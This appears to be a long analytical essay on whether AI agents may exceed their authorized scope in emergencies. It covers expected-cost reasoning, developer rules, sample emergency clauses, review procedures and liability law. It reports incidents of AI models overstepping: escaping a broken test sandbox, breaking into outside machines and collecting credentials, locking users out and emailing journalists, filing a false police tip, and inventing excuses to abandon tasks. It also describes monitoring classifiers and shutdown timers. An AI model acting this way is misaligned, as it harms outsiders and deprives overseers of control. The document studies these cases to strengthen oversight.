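The company kept the decision about accounts for its staff, who may know things that the agent's calculation leaves out. The account might belong to the only person who can run the payroll in the morning. If an agent exceeds its limits whenever it calculates that doing so is better, the limits don't constrain it, and the company can no longer predict what it will do.

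Averages also don't show who benefits and who is harmed. If the agent suspended an account after each of 100 alarms, about 95 of the suspensions would come from false alarms. The company would gain slightly overall, but the employees who couldn't work would get nothing in return, and it is questionable whether saving one party $540 can justify even a small harm to another.

Some harms also don't convert well into money. *The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi and Bindschaedler, 2026) proposes charging agents for the loss that remains after all attempts at recovery. When money, lost data, downtime and legal exposure have no common unit, the charge is a list of separate amounts. One option may then be better on some amounts and worse on others, which again leaves the options only partially ordered.

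In principle, the agent's expected-cost calculation should include the employees' losses, the value of keeping to its limits and the chance that staff know better. With perfect figures, there might be little left to argue about. But the night agent has no figures for most of these things, and the easiest ones to leave out are the ones that count against overstepping. Expected cost is more useful as a veto. An overstep clearly fails if its expected cost is higher than that of the best option within the mandate, as it is for cutting the network here. If its expected cost is lower, the agent still has to meet the other conditions.

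### How errors favour drastic options

If the agent overestimates the chance of an attack or the loss it would cause, the option that prevents more damage, usually the more drastic one, looks better than it is. An agent that mistook the detector's 95% for the chance of an attack would think that suspending the account saved $91,000 compared with the backup, instead of $540. An agent that was 90% certain of an attack, but put the loss at $3 million instead of $2 million, would conclude that it should cut the network, because that would seem $10,000 cheaper than suspending the account.

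Underestimates have the opposite effect, but the two kinds of error are unlikely to offset each other, because they are unlikely to be equally common or equally easy to correct. The night agent can see logs of the attack but may not know that a hospital depends on the company's network, so it will tend to leave out the harm that drastic options would cause. An agent that wrongly settles for a backup can still suspend the account ten minutes later, though it may lose some files in the meantime. If it wrongly cuts the network, the company can't recover the lost business.

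Choosing among several options adds to the problem even when the errors are random, because the option with the lowest estimated harm is more likely than the others to have an estimate that is too low. Companies seldom cut their own networks, so estimates of the harm from doing so are probably among the least reliable. An overestimate does no harm because the agent picks something else, but after an underestimate the agent may cut the network, and so may every other copy of the model that makes the same error.

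One remedy is to stop the agent from making the estimates itself. In the system that Mohammadi and Bindschaedler propose, the charge for an action always comes from specifications that people have written and audited. An unrecognized action gets the highest charge among the kinds of action it could be. These charges can be wrong too, and the researchers consider setting them the main unsolved problem, but any bias the agent has toward acting doesn't affect them.

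An agent can also test whether an overstep would still be worthwhile if its estimates were badly off. For example, it could halve its estimate of the chance of an attack and double its estimate of the overstep's cost. With these changes, suspending the account still beats the backup by $36,000 if the agent was originally 90% certain of an attack. After a single alarm, the backup is better by about $6,700.

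## Raising a concern or declining as the default

Suppose the night agent is 90% certain of an attack, has paged everyone it can, and has reliable figures showing that suspending an account would save the company $86,000. Even then, its developer has probably told it not to suspend the account without permission. OpenAI and Anthropic both want their models to raise a concern or decline in such cases rather than intervene on their own.

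### What developers tell their models

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) publicly describes how the company wants its models to behave. It ranks instructions by authority, with "root" rules at the top. Neither the businesses that build products on the models nor the people who use those products can override these rules.

One of OpenAI's root rules limits an agent to an agreed scope of autonomy. The scope covers which sub-goals the agent may pursue, which side effects are acceptable (such as spending money or reading private data), and when the agent must pause for approval. In one example, a user asks an agent to book everything for a business trip to London through a saved travel account. Before booking, the agent should read back its plan, including a $4,000 budget and a 24-hour deadline, and ask whether to go ahead. Every scope also needs a shutdown timer, and when it runs out, the agent must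 stop until someone confirms a new scope.

OpenAI says the agent must keep to its scope even when going further seems to be in the user's best interest, and that "No exceptions apply". If the agent can't finish the job within its scope, or could do it much better with a wider one, it should tell the user and ask. A company can still widen the scope in advance, for example by letting the night agent disconnect servers during an attack.

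These rules date from September 2025. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list no change to them in the updates of December 2025 and August 2026.

Within its scope, the agent must follow something close to the least-drastic-means requirement. It should keep side effects small and in proportion to the task, and prefer steps that are easy to reverse, especially without the user's help. If a user asks it to delete old promotional emails, it should suggest archiving them instead. OpenAI therefore uses this requirement to choose among permitted actions, never to justify a forbidden one.

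The agent should also act as if its side effects are real, even if it is probably in a simulation, unless someone has explicitly told it otherwise. This rule seems to address the reasoning of Claude Mythos 5, the Anthropic model that attacked real systems while writing that they were simulated, but the exception might have applied because the model's instructions had said it was in a simulation.

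Another root rule is that a model should try to prevent imminent real-world harm. In OpenAI's examples, the model does this by talking to people rather than acting for them:

| Situation | What the model should do | What it should not do |
|---|---|---|
| A stranger is lingering outside the user's home at night | Advise the user, starting with calling the emergency services | Contact the police itself |
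| A video call shows the user working under unstable scaffolding | Warn the user | Stay silent |
| The user walks away from a pan on a lit stove | Wait, then speak up if the pan starts to smoke heavily | Warn before there is a sign of danger, or stay silent once there is |

OpenAI labels contacting the police "Overstepping". This is a strict rule, since a phone call is fairly mild and the user may be in danger. But the user in the example is awake and can call for help in some way. The same answer would be much harder to defend if the user had stopped responding.

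OpenAI says a model must not act as an enforcer of laws or morality, for example through whistleblowing or vigilantism. It also rules out smaller interventions. A model can advise a user who is having trouble with a colleague, but it should never message the colleague on its own to sort things out.

When two root rules conflict, the model should default to inaction. For the night agent, the rule about scope forbids disconnecting the server. The rule about preventing harm might seem to favour it, though that rule seems to be mainly about physical danger and may not cover encrypted files. If the rules do conflict, inaction would mean leaving the server connected, but the agent should still page staff and take backups, which it has permission to do.

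Anthropic's constitution, which sets out how its Claude models should behave, favors raising concerns or declining over taking drastic action alone.

Such documents describe what developers want, and models don't always comply. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says the company usually describes behaviour it hopes to reach within about three months. Emergencies are likely to be new situations, and the same document says a model can learn the right behaviour in training for the wrong reasons and then behave differently in a new situation.

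### The case for the default

OpenAI notes that a model rarely knows the user's full situation or what other safeguards exist. The night agent may not know that a security firm is already watching the intruder and has asked staff to leave the server connected to trace the attack. Greater intelligence wouldn't help if the firm made that request by phone, because the agent would have no record of the call. This argument gets weaker as companies give their agents access to more email, calendars and meeting notes, but much of what people know about a business is never recorded.

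If agents may exceed their limits in an emergency, an attacker can also make them do so just by faking one. A false ransom note could lead the night agent to cut the company off from its own network, which may be all the attacker wanted. Under the default, the agent would respond to the same note by waking an engineer.

OpenAI tells its models not to reinterpret higher-ranking rules even if a message claims, for instance, that thousands of people will die otherwise. In another OpenAI example, a user asks an agent to follow the security instructions on a company web page, which an attacker has altered to include an instruction to turn off two-factor authentication. The agent should point this out and ask the user to confirm before changing anything.

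Attackers can exploit the default too. An attacker who knows that the agent will wait for an engineer can first flood the engineer with false alarms or attack the paging system. The company can reduce this risk by giving the agent several ways to reach people, which is much easier than protecting an agent from every false emergency that someone might invent.

Even without an attacker, the agent often can't verify its own interpretation. It may have no way to tell ransomware from a scheduled encryption job, and biased reasoning can make weak evidence look conclusive. The company can't easily verify the agent's judgment in advance either, since real emergencies are rare and a model may behave differently in a test. This argument would be much weaker if developers could show that a model judged emergencies as well as an experienced engineer, but the argument from limited context would still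 apply.

OpenAI gives a further, more political reason. Its goal is to benefit humanity, but it doesn't want its models to pursue that goal autonomously. OpenAI argues that if it trained them to decide which instructions to obey based on OpenAI's view of what is good for society, it would be deciding moral questions for a vast number of people. This is a good argument against a model that refuses to help a tobacco company write a business plan. It is weaker in the night-server case, where nobody morally objects to saving the files.

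### Many copies, one mistake

A small error rate matters more when many copies of a model are at work. Suppose 100 copies each face a situation in which an overstep would be wrong, and each has a 1% chance of judging it necessary. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one copy oversteps is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

If 100 copies of an agent err independently, each copy's chance of error must be about 0.05% to keep the chance of at least one overstep to 5%. With 1,000 copies and a 1% chance of error each, at least one overstep is practically certain.

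Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg described a closely related problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). It arises when several well-meaning people can each take an action that would affect everyone. If they all act on their own judgment, the action goes ahead whenever the most optimistic of them thinks it is a good idea, even if all the others disagree. In one of their examples, scientists accidentally create a dangerous virus. Most think publishing the discovery is too risky, but one disagrees and mentions it at a conference.

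This can happen even when everyone in the group is unselfish and careful. Everyone's estimate of the benefits contains some error, and in a larger group it's more likely that someone's estimate is far too high. Bostrom and colleagues argue that people in this position should be more willing to conform, for example by discussing the decision first or deferring to the group.

The curse applies most directly to agents that share a decision. If 100 copies are working through a company's files and any of them could send a suspicious contract to a newspaper, the contract is public as soon as one copy sends it. The night agents of 100 different companies don't share a decision, because each decides only about its own company's servers. On average, one company would suffer an unnecessary outage and have a fair complaint against the developer, but each company's risk is 1% however many others use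 the model.

Copies of one model don't make independent errors because they have had the same training, so an alert that misleads one may mislead many. In the extreme case, all 100 copies make the same choice, with a 1% chance that they all overstep and a 99% chance that none does. The average number of oversteps is one whether errors are shared or independent. Shared errors are better when a single overstep does all the damage, as with the contract, since the chance of a leak falls from 63% to 1%. They are worse when the damage adds up, because 100 companies could lose their networks on the same night and compete for the same repair crews.

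This also limits what a company gains by having a second copy approve each overstep. If the two copies made errors independently, the chance of at least one wrongful overstep among the 100 agents would fall from 63% to about 1%, but if they made identical errors, the second copy would approve every mistake. A person or another developer's model is likely to be a better check.

The same arithmetic applies to declining. If each copy has a 1% chance of wrongly refusing a task, there is also a 63% chance that at least one of them does. But a wrongful refusal is usually easy to correct, because the user can explain the task again, do it themselves or try another model, whereas nobody can retrieve the contract once the newspaper has it. Refusals are more serious when a job needs every agent, since one refusal could then stop the whole job.

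### When declining does harm

Declining can itself be harmful, which is the most obvious objection to the default. OpenAI accepts this in some settings, and tells its models never to quit a conversation about a user's mental health. In the night-server case, the company may lose a lot of files if the agent waits.

The usual reply is that the company chose to bear this risk. It kept the decision about accounts for its staff, and if it finds the losses too high, it can authorize the agent to suspend accounts in future. This reply is good when the principal bears the harm, but weaker when the harm falls on outsiders who had no say in the agent's instructions, such as patients whose hospital depends on the company's network. In such cases, the argument for the default depends on whether agents that intervened would do more harm than good overall. The answer will vary by model and could change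 as models improve.

An agent may also decline for bad reasons. Anthropic found mild forms of biased reasoning in roughly 2% to 3% of Mythos 5's training episodes. In 18.6% of those, the model invented an excuse to give up, for example by calling a task infeasible, reconsidering, and then declaring it impossible anyway. Reviewers should therefore check the reasons for refusals too, particularly when the task was tedious.

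### Stopping halfway

Stopping partway through a task can be worse than finishing it or never starting. In Liu and colleagues' rebooking task, for example, an agent that declined to continue after cancelling the old flight would have left the user with no flight.

An agent should raise concerns before the first step that is hard to undo. OpenAI also tells agents to prepare for interruptions by trying, before any irreversible step, to limit the damage if the plan fails or someone shuts them down. For example, an agent could make a backup, do a trial run or write down how to reverse what it has done.

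An agent may discover a problem only halfway through a task, even if it prepared carefully. Suppose the night agent has permission to move a database to a new server and begins to doubt the instructions after switching off the old one. Before stopping, it can turn the old server back on, which its permission already covers, and then explain why it declined to continue. If it instead discovers that the move is copying customer records to a thief, it should stop the transfer at once, even though this leaves the database unavailable.

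The default still leaves the agent some difficult decisions, such as where it can safely stop. But these decisions are about work the agent is already doing, which it probably understands better than the affairs of the whole company.

The shutdown timer can cause the same problem if it runs out during the move. The company should give the agent enough time to finish or reverse its current step.

### When the principal is the wrongdoer

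Raising a concern achieves little if it goes to the person doing wrong. Suppose a finance director tells an agent to alter some invoices before an audit. If the agent raises the matter with the director, he may give the job to someone else and hide the evidence.

The agent can at least refuse to take part, and OpenAI requires its models to refuse when a user asks for help with something illicit. The agent works for the company, so the director isn't its principal here. If the company has named a second contact, such as its compliance officer or audit committee, the agent can report to that contact without exceeding its mandate. A reporting channel reduced misconduct in both of Gomez's experiments.

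The developer may also be able to act. OpenAI's automated systems look for possible violations of its usage policies, and after a human review the company may refer a case to the police if it involves an imminent threat of serious physical harm or another severe risk to public safety. This leaves the decision to people who can compare the case with others and make inquiries. However, altered invoices would presumably not meet the threshold for a police referral.

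These replies don't cover every case. If the owner of a small firm is committing the fraud, there may be no independent contact to name. An agent that follows the default will refuse to alter the invoices, but the fraud may continue without its help, and a bolder agent might have exposed it. People who support the default have to accept this loss, on the grounds that bolder agents would also report many innocent people.

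An agent can still help an employee who asks how to report the fraud. The employee then decides whether to report it, and can later answer questions about the evidence.

### Claude Opus 4's reports to outsiders

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, published in May 2025, describes test scenarios in which the model found serious wrongdoing by its users. When testers gave it access to a command line and told it something like "act boldly" or "take initiative", it often took drastic steps, including locking users out of systems and emailing journalists and law enforcement. Anthropic warned that this behaviour could misfire if users gave the model incomplete or misleading information.

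These tests are hard to interpret because an agent told to act boldly could reasonably think it has a wider mandate than usual. The results are therefore weak evidence of how often the model would report an ordinary user. They are better evidence about manipulation, since the model acted on wrongdoing that the testers had invented. A malicious user could plant similar evidence to get a rival's agent to denounce the rival.

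Emailing journalists would also be hard to justify under the least-drastic-means requirement, even if the evidence were real, because an agent that can refuse the work or contact a single regulator has a milder option. Locking a user out is easier to undo than emailing a newspaper, but it can still do serious harm if other people depend on what the user is running.

### Whether asking prevents oversteps

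AuthorizationBench, which let agents send questions to a simulated principal at any time, provides some evidence on asking first. Zhang and colleagues found that agents overstepped in 14.0% of the runs in which they had consulted the principal before completing the task, and in 21.6% of the others. Agents consulted the principal in 31.8% of runs overall, but Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 45.6% of its runs and Gemini 3.8 Flash in only 8.3%.

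The association between consultation and fewer oversteps doesn't prove that asking prevented any. A more cautious model may both ask more and overstep less. After adjustment for the model, its reasoning effort, the software running it and the field of work, the odds of an overstep were still 40% lower in runs with a consultation (95% confidence interval 25% to 52%). The direction was the same for all four models at both levels of reasoning effort. But the analysis didn't adjust for the individual task, and some tasks may both invite a question and offer less temptation to overstep. A better test would be to instruct a random half of the agents to ask first.

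Asking is not enough on its own, since agents still overstepped in about one in seven of the runs where they asked. An agent may ask which folder to tidy and then delete files without asking whether it should. Claude Sonnet 5 asked most often, but GPT-5.6 Sol had a lower overstep rate.

The simulated principal was also more dependable than most people. It answered whenever an agent contacted it, accepted proposals within the agent's authority and refused the rest. A real manager might approve a request without reading all of it. OpenAI warns that users who have to confirm trivial actions may get into the habit of approving everything, so an agent that asks about every small step could lead users to review its important questions less carefully.

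The benchmark also doesn't test what an agent does when nobody replies, which is the night agent's situation. An agent that is good at asking might still fail to wait for an answer.

### An agent that couldn't stop

The default depends on the agent having some way to ask or stop. In the fourth incident in Anthropic's September 2026 assessment, the model tried to stop but couldn't.

The incident took place in January 2026, when an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 was doing the same kind of hacking exercise as the models in the other three incidents. The model accidentally gave its target machine the same network address as another machine, which made the target unreachable and the exercise impossible. According to Anthropic, the model recognized the problem and tried to end the task with a command, but the command failed because Anthropic had misconfigured the testing software. The model tried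 to give up seven more times during the run.

After the first failure, the model tried other permitted ways to reach the target. When these failed too, it explored its surroundings and found a route to the real internet, which the test should have blocked. It got into another organisation's machine and used a password it found in a file there to gain administrator access. It then collected more credentials, changed the system's settings to make it easier to enter, and read one person's personal information. The run ended when the model used up its token allowance.

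Anthropic is less worried about this incident than about the other three, largely because the model tried to stop. That seems fair, but the broken command doesn't excuse the break-in. There was no harm to avert, and the model could have kept reporting that the exercise was broken until its tokens ran out. In its written reasoning, the model never questioned whether it was authorized to attack the other machines, and in about 1% of that reasoning it considered that they might belong to someone unconnected with the exercise.

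A working stop command would probably have prevented the harm, since the model first tried to stop before it reached anyone else's system. Permission to quit without penalty, which worked on the research model in re-runs, would not have helped, because the model was already trying to quit. A company should test its agent's stop command before relying on it, and give the agent another way to stop, such as messaging a named person. If a stop command fails, the surrounding software should suspend the agent and alert someone instead of returning it to the task.

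The software can also request the user's approval on the agent's behalf. Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, has an "auto mode" in which a separate classifier checks proposed actions and blocks any that look dangerous. After three blocks in a row, the user gets a request to approve the action. Anthropic estimated that in the three earlier incidents, the classifier would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Claude Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the research model's. The last figure may be low because that attack looked so much like a normal exercise.

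In a small number of re-runs, Opus 4.7 generally gave up its attack on the real company when blocked, while Mythos 5 often tried something similar and was blocked again. Anthropic thinks the classifier would mostly have stopped Mythos 5 anyway, because the model's workarounds were simple, but Anthropic didn't test this thoroughly.

A shutdown timer would limit even the actions that a classifier misses. The runs in the four incidents each involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work. A one-hour timer would have ended all of them early, provided that the software enforced it and didn't rely on the agent to track the time.

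## Writing the rule and reviewing its use

If a company wants its agent to do more in some emergencies than raise a concern, it should write down which emergencies count and what the agent may do in them. The clause below is for the agent that watches the company's servers at night. It allows the agent to disconnect a server and to suspend an account, both of which its ordinary mandate excludes.

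### A sample clause

1. The agent may use this clause only while someone appears to be encrypting or deleting company data, and only if two independent sources of evidence show it.
2. It must first page and phone the on-call engineer, the backup engineer and the security manager. It must then wait ten minutes for an answer, unless the damage reaches another server sooner.
3. If nobody answers, and nothing in its ordinary mandate would adequately limit the damage, it may disconnect an affected server or suspend an account that the attacker is using. It may do nothing else under this clause. It may never delete data, alter logs or backups, take the payment system offline, give anyone new access, or contact anyone outside the company.
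4. Before each act, it must save a record that it can't edit later. The record must state the harm, the evidence, the calls it made, and why each milder option would fail.
5. Its authority under this clause ends 15 minutes after its first act or after three acts, whichever comes first. Anything it has disconnected or suspended stays that way until a person decides otherwise.
6. Within a minute of each act, it must tell all three people what it did and how to reverse it. It must keep calling until one of them replies.
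7. Once one of them replies, or the evidence no longer points to an attack, it must stop using this clause and return to its ordinary work.

Each part replaces a looser wording that an agent could satisfy without meeting its purpose:

| Part | Loose wording | What an agent could do under it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Trigger | "In a serious emergency" | Treat an outdated program as an emergency |
| 2. Contact | "After trying to reach staff" | Email a shared inbox at 3 a.m. and act a second later |
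| 3. Limits | "Without destructive actions" | Cut off the whole network, which destroys nothing |
| 4. Record | "Documenting its reasons" | Write the reasons afterwards to suit what happened |
| 5. Time limit | "For as long as necessary" | Decide every hour that it is still necessary |
| 6. Notice | "Informing staff promptly" | Mention the act on the fourth page of the morning report |
| 7. Return | "Resuming normal duties when safe" | Never consider it quite safe, and rewrite the firewall in the meantime |

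The trigger requires two sources because most single alarms from the night agent's detector are false. By naming one kind of harm and two permitted acts, the company also makes most of the proportionality judgment itself. It has decided that stopping the destruction of its data justifies losing a server or an account for a night, so the agent can't cite a bigger catastrophe to justify a more drastic act.

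The ten-minute wait is a starting point, which the company could adjust after checking how long its engineers usually take to answer at night. The exception for spreading damage is probably the easiest part of the rule to abuse, because an agent inclined to act has a reason to conclude that the damage is spreading. Software could make that judgment instead by counting the servers with changed files.

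The third part relies on a short list of permitted acts because nobody can list everything an agent shouldn't do. The prohibitions still help when someone could read a permitted act too broadly. Without them, the agent could call the payment system an affected server and take it offline.

Software should enforce as much of this as possible. It can withhold the credentials for disconnecting servers until the calls are in the phone log and the record exists, then revoke them after 15 minutes. The servers stay disconnected after the authority expires, unlike a hospital restraint, which ends when its order does. The duty to return follows the same principle as an escaped prisoner's duty to surrender once the danger has passed.

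### How hospitals use emergency access

Hospitals have had similar exceptions for at least twenty years. Many let staff "break the glass", or open a patient record that the system normally closes to them. According to the American Medical Association, the usual safeguards are that the user gives extra proof of identity and a specific reason, and that security or compliance staff monitor each access. *Access Control in Healthcare Information Systems* (2009), a doctoral thesis, explains that medical care is too unpredictable for strict access rules, and that in a crisis getting the information matters more than privacy.

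*A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems* (Rostad and Edsberg, 2006) examined access logs from a Norwegian hospital that relied heavily on such exceptions. Staff used them so often and so widely that the researchers did not consider them exceptions. Checking the log for misuse wasn't feasible because it was huge and staff had often given uninformative reasons or picked one from a preset list. *Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice* cites Norwegian figures in which staff had authorized themselves to open about half of 100,000 patient records, and roughly 45% of users had done so.

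Australia's national patient record system has an emergency override. Use of the override rose from 80 times in July 2018 to 205 in March 2019, according to Government News, although the system was changing during that period to include everyone who didn't opt out.

For *My Health Record Emergency Access*, Australia's privacy regulator, the OAIC, surveyed 150 general practices and 150 pharmacies. It chose them because central logs showed they had used the override in 2022, yet 65% of respondents said they hadn't. Only 28% said they recorded each use, and fewer than 13% reviewed their access logs. A written policy didn't help much, since almost half of the 89 that had one on keeping such records kept none.

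The Australian law is similar to the sample clause. Staff must usually have a reasonable belief that opening the record is necessary to lessen or prevent a serious threat to someone, and that getting the patient's consent is unreasonable or impracticable. More than 63% of respondents gave no reason that met the law's emergency conditions, though this seems to include many who didn't know that anyone had used the override. A common reason was that the patient had agreed, which can make the access lawful but doesn't meet those conditions. Only 5% gave no lawful reason. Staff seem to have used the override more for convenience than for snooping, although the OAIC warns that respondents may have underreported misuse.

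Nurses show a similar habit with automated medicine cabinets, which have an override that lets them skip a pharmacist's check in urgent cases. *Benefits and challenges associated with implementation and ongoing use*, a review of research on these cabinets, describes frequent overrides in cases that weren't urgent. Suggested causes include poor training, confusion about which overrides the rules allow, and queues at the cabinet.

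When an exception becomes routine, the ordinary rules may not fit the work. Rostad and Edsberg found the informative reasons in the log a useful starting point for giving staff the access they needed without an override. If the night agent invokes its clause every other week because of the same encryption job, the company should correct the alert. If engineers approve the same disconnection every time, the company could add it to the ordinary mandate.

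The comparison has limits. Opening a record has no visible effect on anyone, so overuse can go unnoticed for years, whereas people notice when a server disappears. But suspending a rarely used account at night is nearly as hard to notice as opening a record, and software can suspend accounts far more often than a nurse can open records.

Some health systems have stronger checks. Becker's Hospital Review's *VUMC warns employees about inappropriately accessing EHR systems* reports that a break-the-glass alert at Vanderbilt University Medical Center automatically triggers a detailed audit. The American records exchange Hixny reviews every emergency request, according to its *User Audits*. A company could easily do the same for an agent that uses its clause a few times a year. Dekker's *Flexible Access Control for Dynamic Collaborative Environments* proposes that users justify their actions afterwards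 in a form a computer can check, which would suit an agent better than a busy nurse. The computer could confirm that a call took place, but not that the backup would have failed.

Denmark checks who has opened patients' records whether or not staff have declared an emergency. According to *Nationwide citizen access to their health data*, patients get a letter if a doctor who isn't treating them has opened their record, and auditors regularly check a random sample of the logs. They find a small number of abuses each year, a few of them serious enough to lead to a sentence.

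### The false tip to Philadelphia police

An agent that doesn't realize it has overstepped won't report itself. On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted an invented tip about an unsolved homicide through a Philadelphia police website. Anthropic discovered this 72 days later, on 28 September, and told the police on 7 October, according to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026). Anthropic published its account, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), on 9 October.

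The model's job was to invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. Its instructions told it never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but didn't rule out submitting forms. In its tip to Philadelphia police, the model wrote that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" near the street named on the page. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) notes that the page contained no description of the killer. Anthropic thinks the model was only producing example content and wasn't trying to mislead anyone.

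The tip was still an overstep. A reasonable person who asked for example tasks would not expect the model to make a false statement to the police, and Anthropic says the model should not have submitted the form. A list of prohibitions can miss something its writers would have forbidden if they had thought of it, as happened with these instructions. A list of permitted acts, such as reading pages and filling in forms without sending them, would have excluded the tip.

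The sample clause about notice would not have helped here, because the model did not claim an emergency and apparently identified nothing to report. The police were also unaware of the tip, because it had gone to spam. If it had reached detectives, they could have spent weeks looking for a witness who didn't exist before Anthropic could warn them.

Anthropic has been slow to find other oversteps as well. In a letter to the company, US congressman Casar (2026) points out that the earliest of the three break-ins it disclosed in July happened in April and went undetected for about three months. Anthropic began looking on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. Its first scan covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed a batch that contained a break-in from January. According to SecurityWeek, Anthropic found that batch in August while compiling material for METR, an outside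 organisation investigating the incidents. Preparing for an outside review can therefore help uncover incidents before the reviewers read the material.

A company therefore needs to detect oversteps without relying on the agent's own reports. It could compare each outgoing request with a list of permitted destinations and acts, and hold anything unusual for a person to check. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that Anthropic shut down the automated test after finding the tip and added a validation step for future tests. Anthropic also turned off internet access in all its internal tests until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably caught such behaviour.

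### Reviewing an overstep

Someone should check the agent's work within minutes of an emergency act and review the decision in full over the following days. The full review has four steps:

1. Rebuild what the agent knew when it acted.
2. Have someone else list the options it had.
3. Judge the decision without considering how things turned out.
4. Decide what should change in the rule, the model and the company's own arrangements.

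To reconstruct what the agent knew, the reviewer needs timestamped records of the instructions in force, the alerts, the results of each command and the people it could contact. The reviewer should also check what was in the model's working memory, since the software may have dropped an instruction from it. In his letter, Casar asked Anthropic about the prompts it gave its models, their written reasoning, and whether anyone had collected or reviewed network logs. He argued that without the logs, outsiders can't evaluate the company's assurances about its safeguards. A reviewer inside a company has the same problem if the team that runs the agent chooses what the reviewer sees.

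For the second step, an engineer or a separate copy of the model writes an independent list, and the reviewer applies the honesty checks described earlier.

The reviewer should write a verdict before learning the outcome, because people tend to judge a decision more harshly when it ends badly. If the night agent suspends an account only when an attack is 90% likely, about 10 of every 100 suspensions will still be false alarms, even though those decisions were as good as the other 90. If it suspends an account after every alarm, about 4 or 5 of every 100 suspensions will stop a real attack. Those few will look like good decisions, but they were bad ones because an attack was unlikely each time. If a developer rewards them in training, the model will learn to suspend accounts on weak evidence.

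The company can't always hide the outcome from the reviewer, since everyone in the office may know that the database survived. In that case, it can ask an engineer from another team to do the review, or at least make the reviewer state what evidence would have justified the act before comparing that with the evidence the agent had.

The last step depends on what went wrong:

| What the reviewer finds | What should follow |
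|---|---|
| The agent followed the clause, but the clause allowed a poor decision | Rewrite the clause without faulting the agent |
| The agent broke the clause or gave a false reason | Suspend the clause for that model and tell the developer, who can test whether other copies do the same |
| The contact list was out of date, or the credentials allowed too much | The company corrects its own arrangements |
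| The agent keeps using the clause for the same reason | Fix the cause or change the ordinary mandate |

One incident can have several of these causes. Reviewers who blamed only the model for the PocketOS deletion would have left the overly broad token and the missing undo function in place.

The company should also review a random sample of ordinary nights, as Denmark does with its patient records, because a review that starts only when an agent declares an emergency will miss cases like the Philadelphia tip.

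### Reporting duties and legal responsibility

California's SB 53 requires developers of frontier models, the most powerful AI models, to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Counsel Stack reproduces the text of both requirements.

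Most oversteps would not qualify as critical safety incidents, which the law defines narrowly. Its main examples are a loss of control over a model that causes death or injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk. An analysis by the California State Assembly describes catastrophic risks as ones that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. A model's deception of its developer to get around monitoring can also qualify, but only if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Suspending an employee's account falls far below the threshold. If the night agent cut off a network that a hospital relied on and a patient died, the developer might have to report it.

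New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Paypers reports in *New York RAISE Act* (2026) that AI developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. This shorter deadline probably won't matter for an ordinary overstep either, since this act, too, is aimed at severe harm.

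Both laws put the reporting duty on the developer, so a company that only runs an agent has no duty under them. It may have other duties, such as those under data-breach laws or its contracts with customers. The Philadelphia tip injured nobody, so it probably fell outside SB 53. Even if it had qualified, the 15 days would have run from 28 September, when Anthropic found it, and would not have covered the 72 days before that.

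Starting in 2027, California will publish only an anonymized yearly summary of what it learns, and the reports themselves are exempt from public-records requests. A company choosing an agent can't rely on these reports to find out how often a particular model exceeds its limits, so it will need to ask the developer and keep its own records.

An AI agent can't be sued, so a person or company has to answer for what it does, usually starting with the company that deployed it. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia held the airline responsible for wrong information that its website's chatbot had given a customer about bereavement fares, and rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, prevents defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing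 that the system caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable or that someone else was at fault.

The developer may share the responsibility if the model was defective or if the developer was careless about safeguards, and its contract with the company may determine who ultimately pays. Courts have settled few of these questions for AI agents. ABC News mentions a lawsuit against OpenAI over agents that allegedly got into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, during a test.

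If the agent disconnects a server under a written exception and customers lose their orders, the company can hardly say that the agent exceeded its instructions. Nor does the clause bind the customers, who never agreed to it. A company should therefore get legal advice on the clause before giving it to the agent, particularly if outsiders depend on the systems it covers.

### Whether a written exception is a ready excuse

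The obvious objection to the sample clause is that an agent can learn from it exactly what to say. An agent already inclined to disconnect a server must report two sources of evidence, some unanswered calls and a reason for rejecting each milder option, and it can write all of that in seconds. Claude Mythos 5 used what it had been told about a simulation as an excuse of this kind. In the Norwegian hospital logs, people did something similar when a computer offered them a list of acceptable reasons.

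The usual reply is that unwritten exceptions are harder to review. If a company leaves its agent to decide what counts as an emergency, each copy may apply different conditions, and the reviewer has nothing definite to compare the act with. The Australian survey supports this. Because the law stated its conditions, the regulator could see that many of the reasons staff gave didn't meet them. The central log also revealed uses that the clinics and pharmacies didn't know about. But the written conditions didn't stop staff from using the override for convenience.

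This reply works against unwritten exceptions but not against a flat ban. Under a ban, the reviewer only has to show that the agent disconnected the server, and no argument about evidence or alternatives can excuse it. A company gives up that simplicity when it writes an exception, so it should do so only if it expects a real benefit. The benefit is small if an engineer nearly always answers within five minutes.

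The objection is weaker when releasing the power doesn't depend on what the agent says. Software can confirm that the calls took place, that ten minutes passed and that files on a second server changed. The company can also leave the clause out of the agent's normal instructions and have the software supply it only after these checks, so the agent can't plan around it from the start of the shift. A model might still learn to expect the clause, and an attacker who knows about it could try to fake the conditions.

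The agent would still have to judge whether the evidence really points to an attack and whether a milder option would be enough. The clause can't ensure that the agent judges honestly, but it limits what the agent can gain from a wrong judgment by permitting only two acts, both of which an engineer can reverse in the morning.

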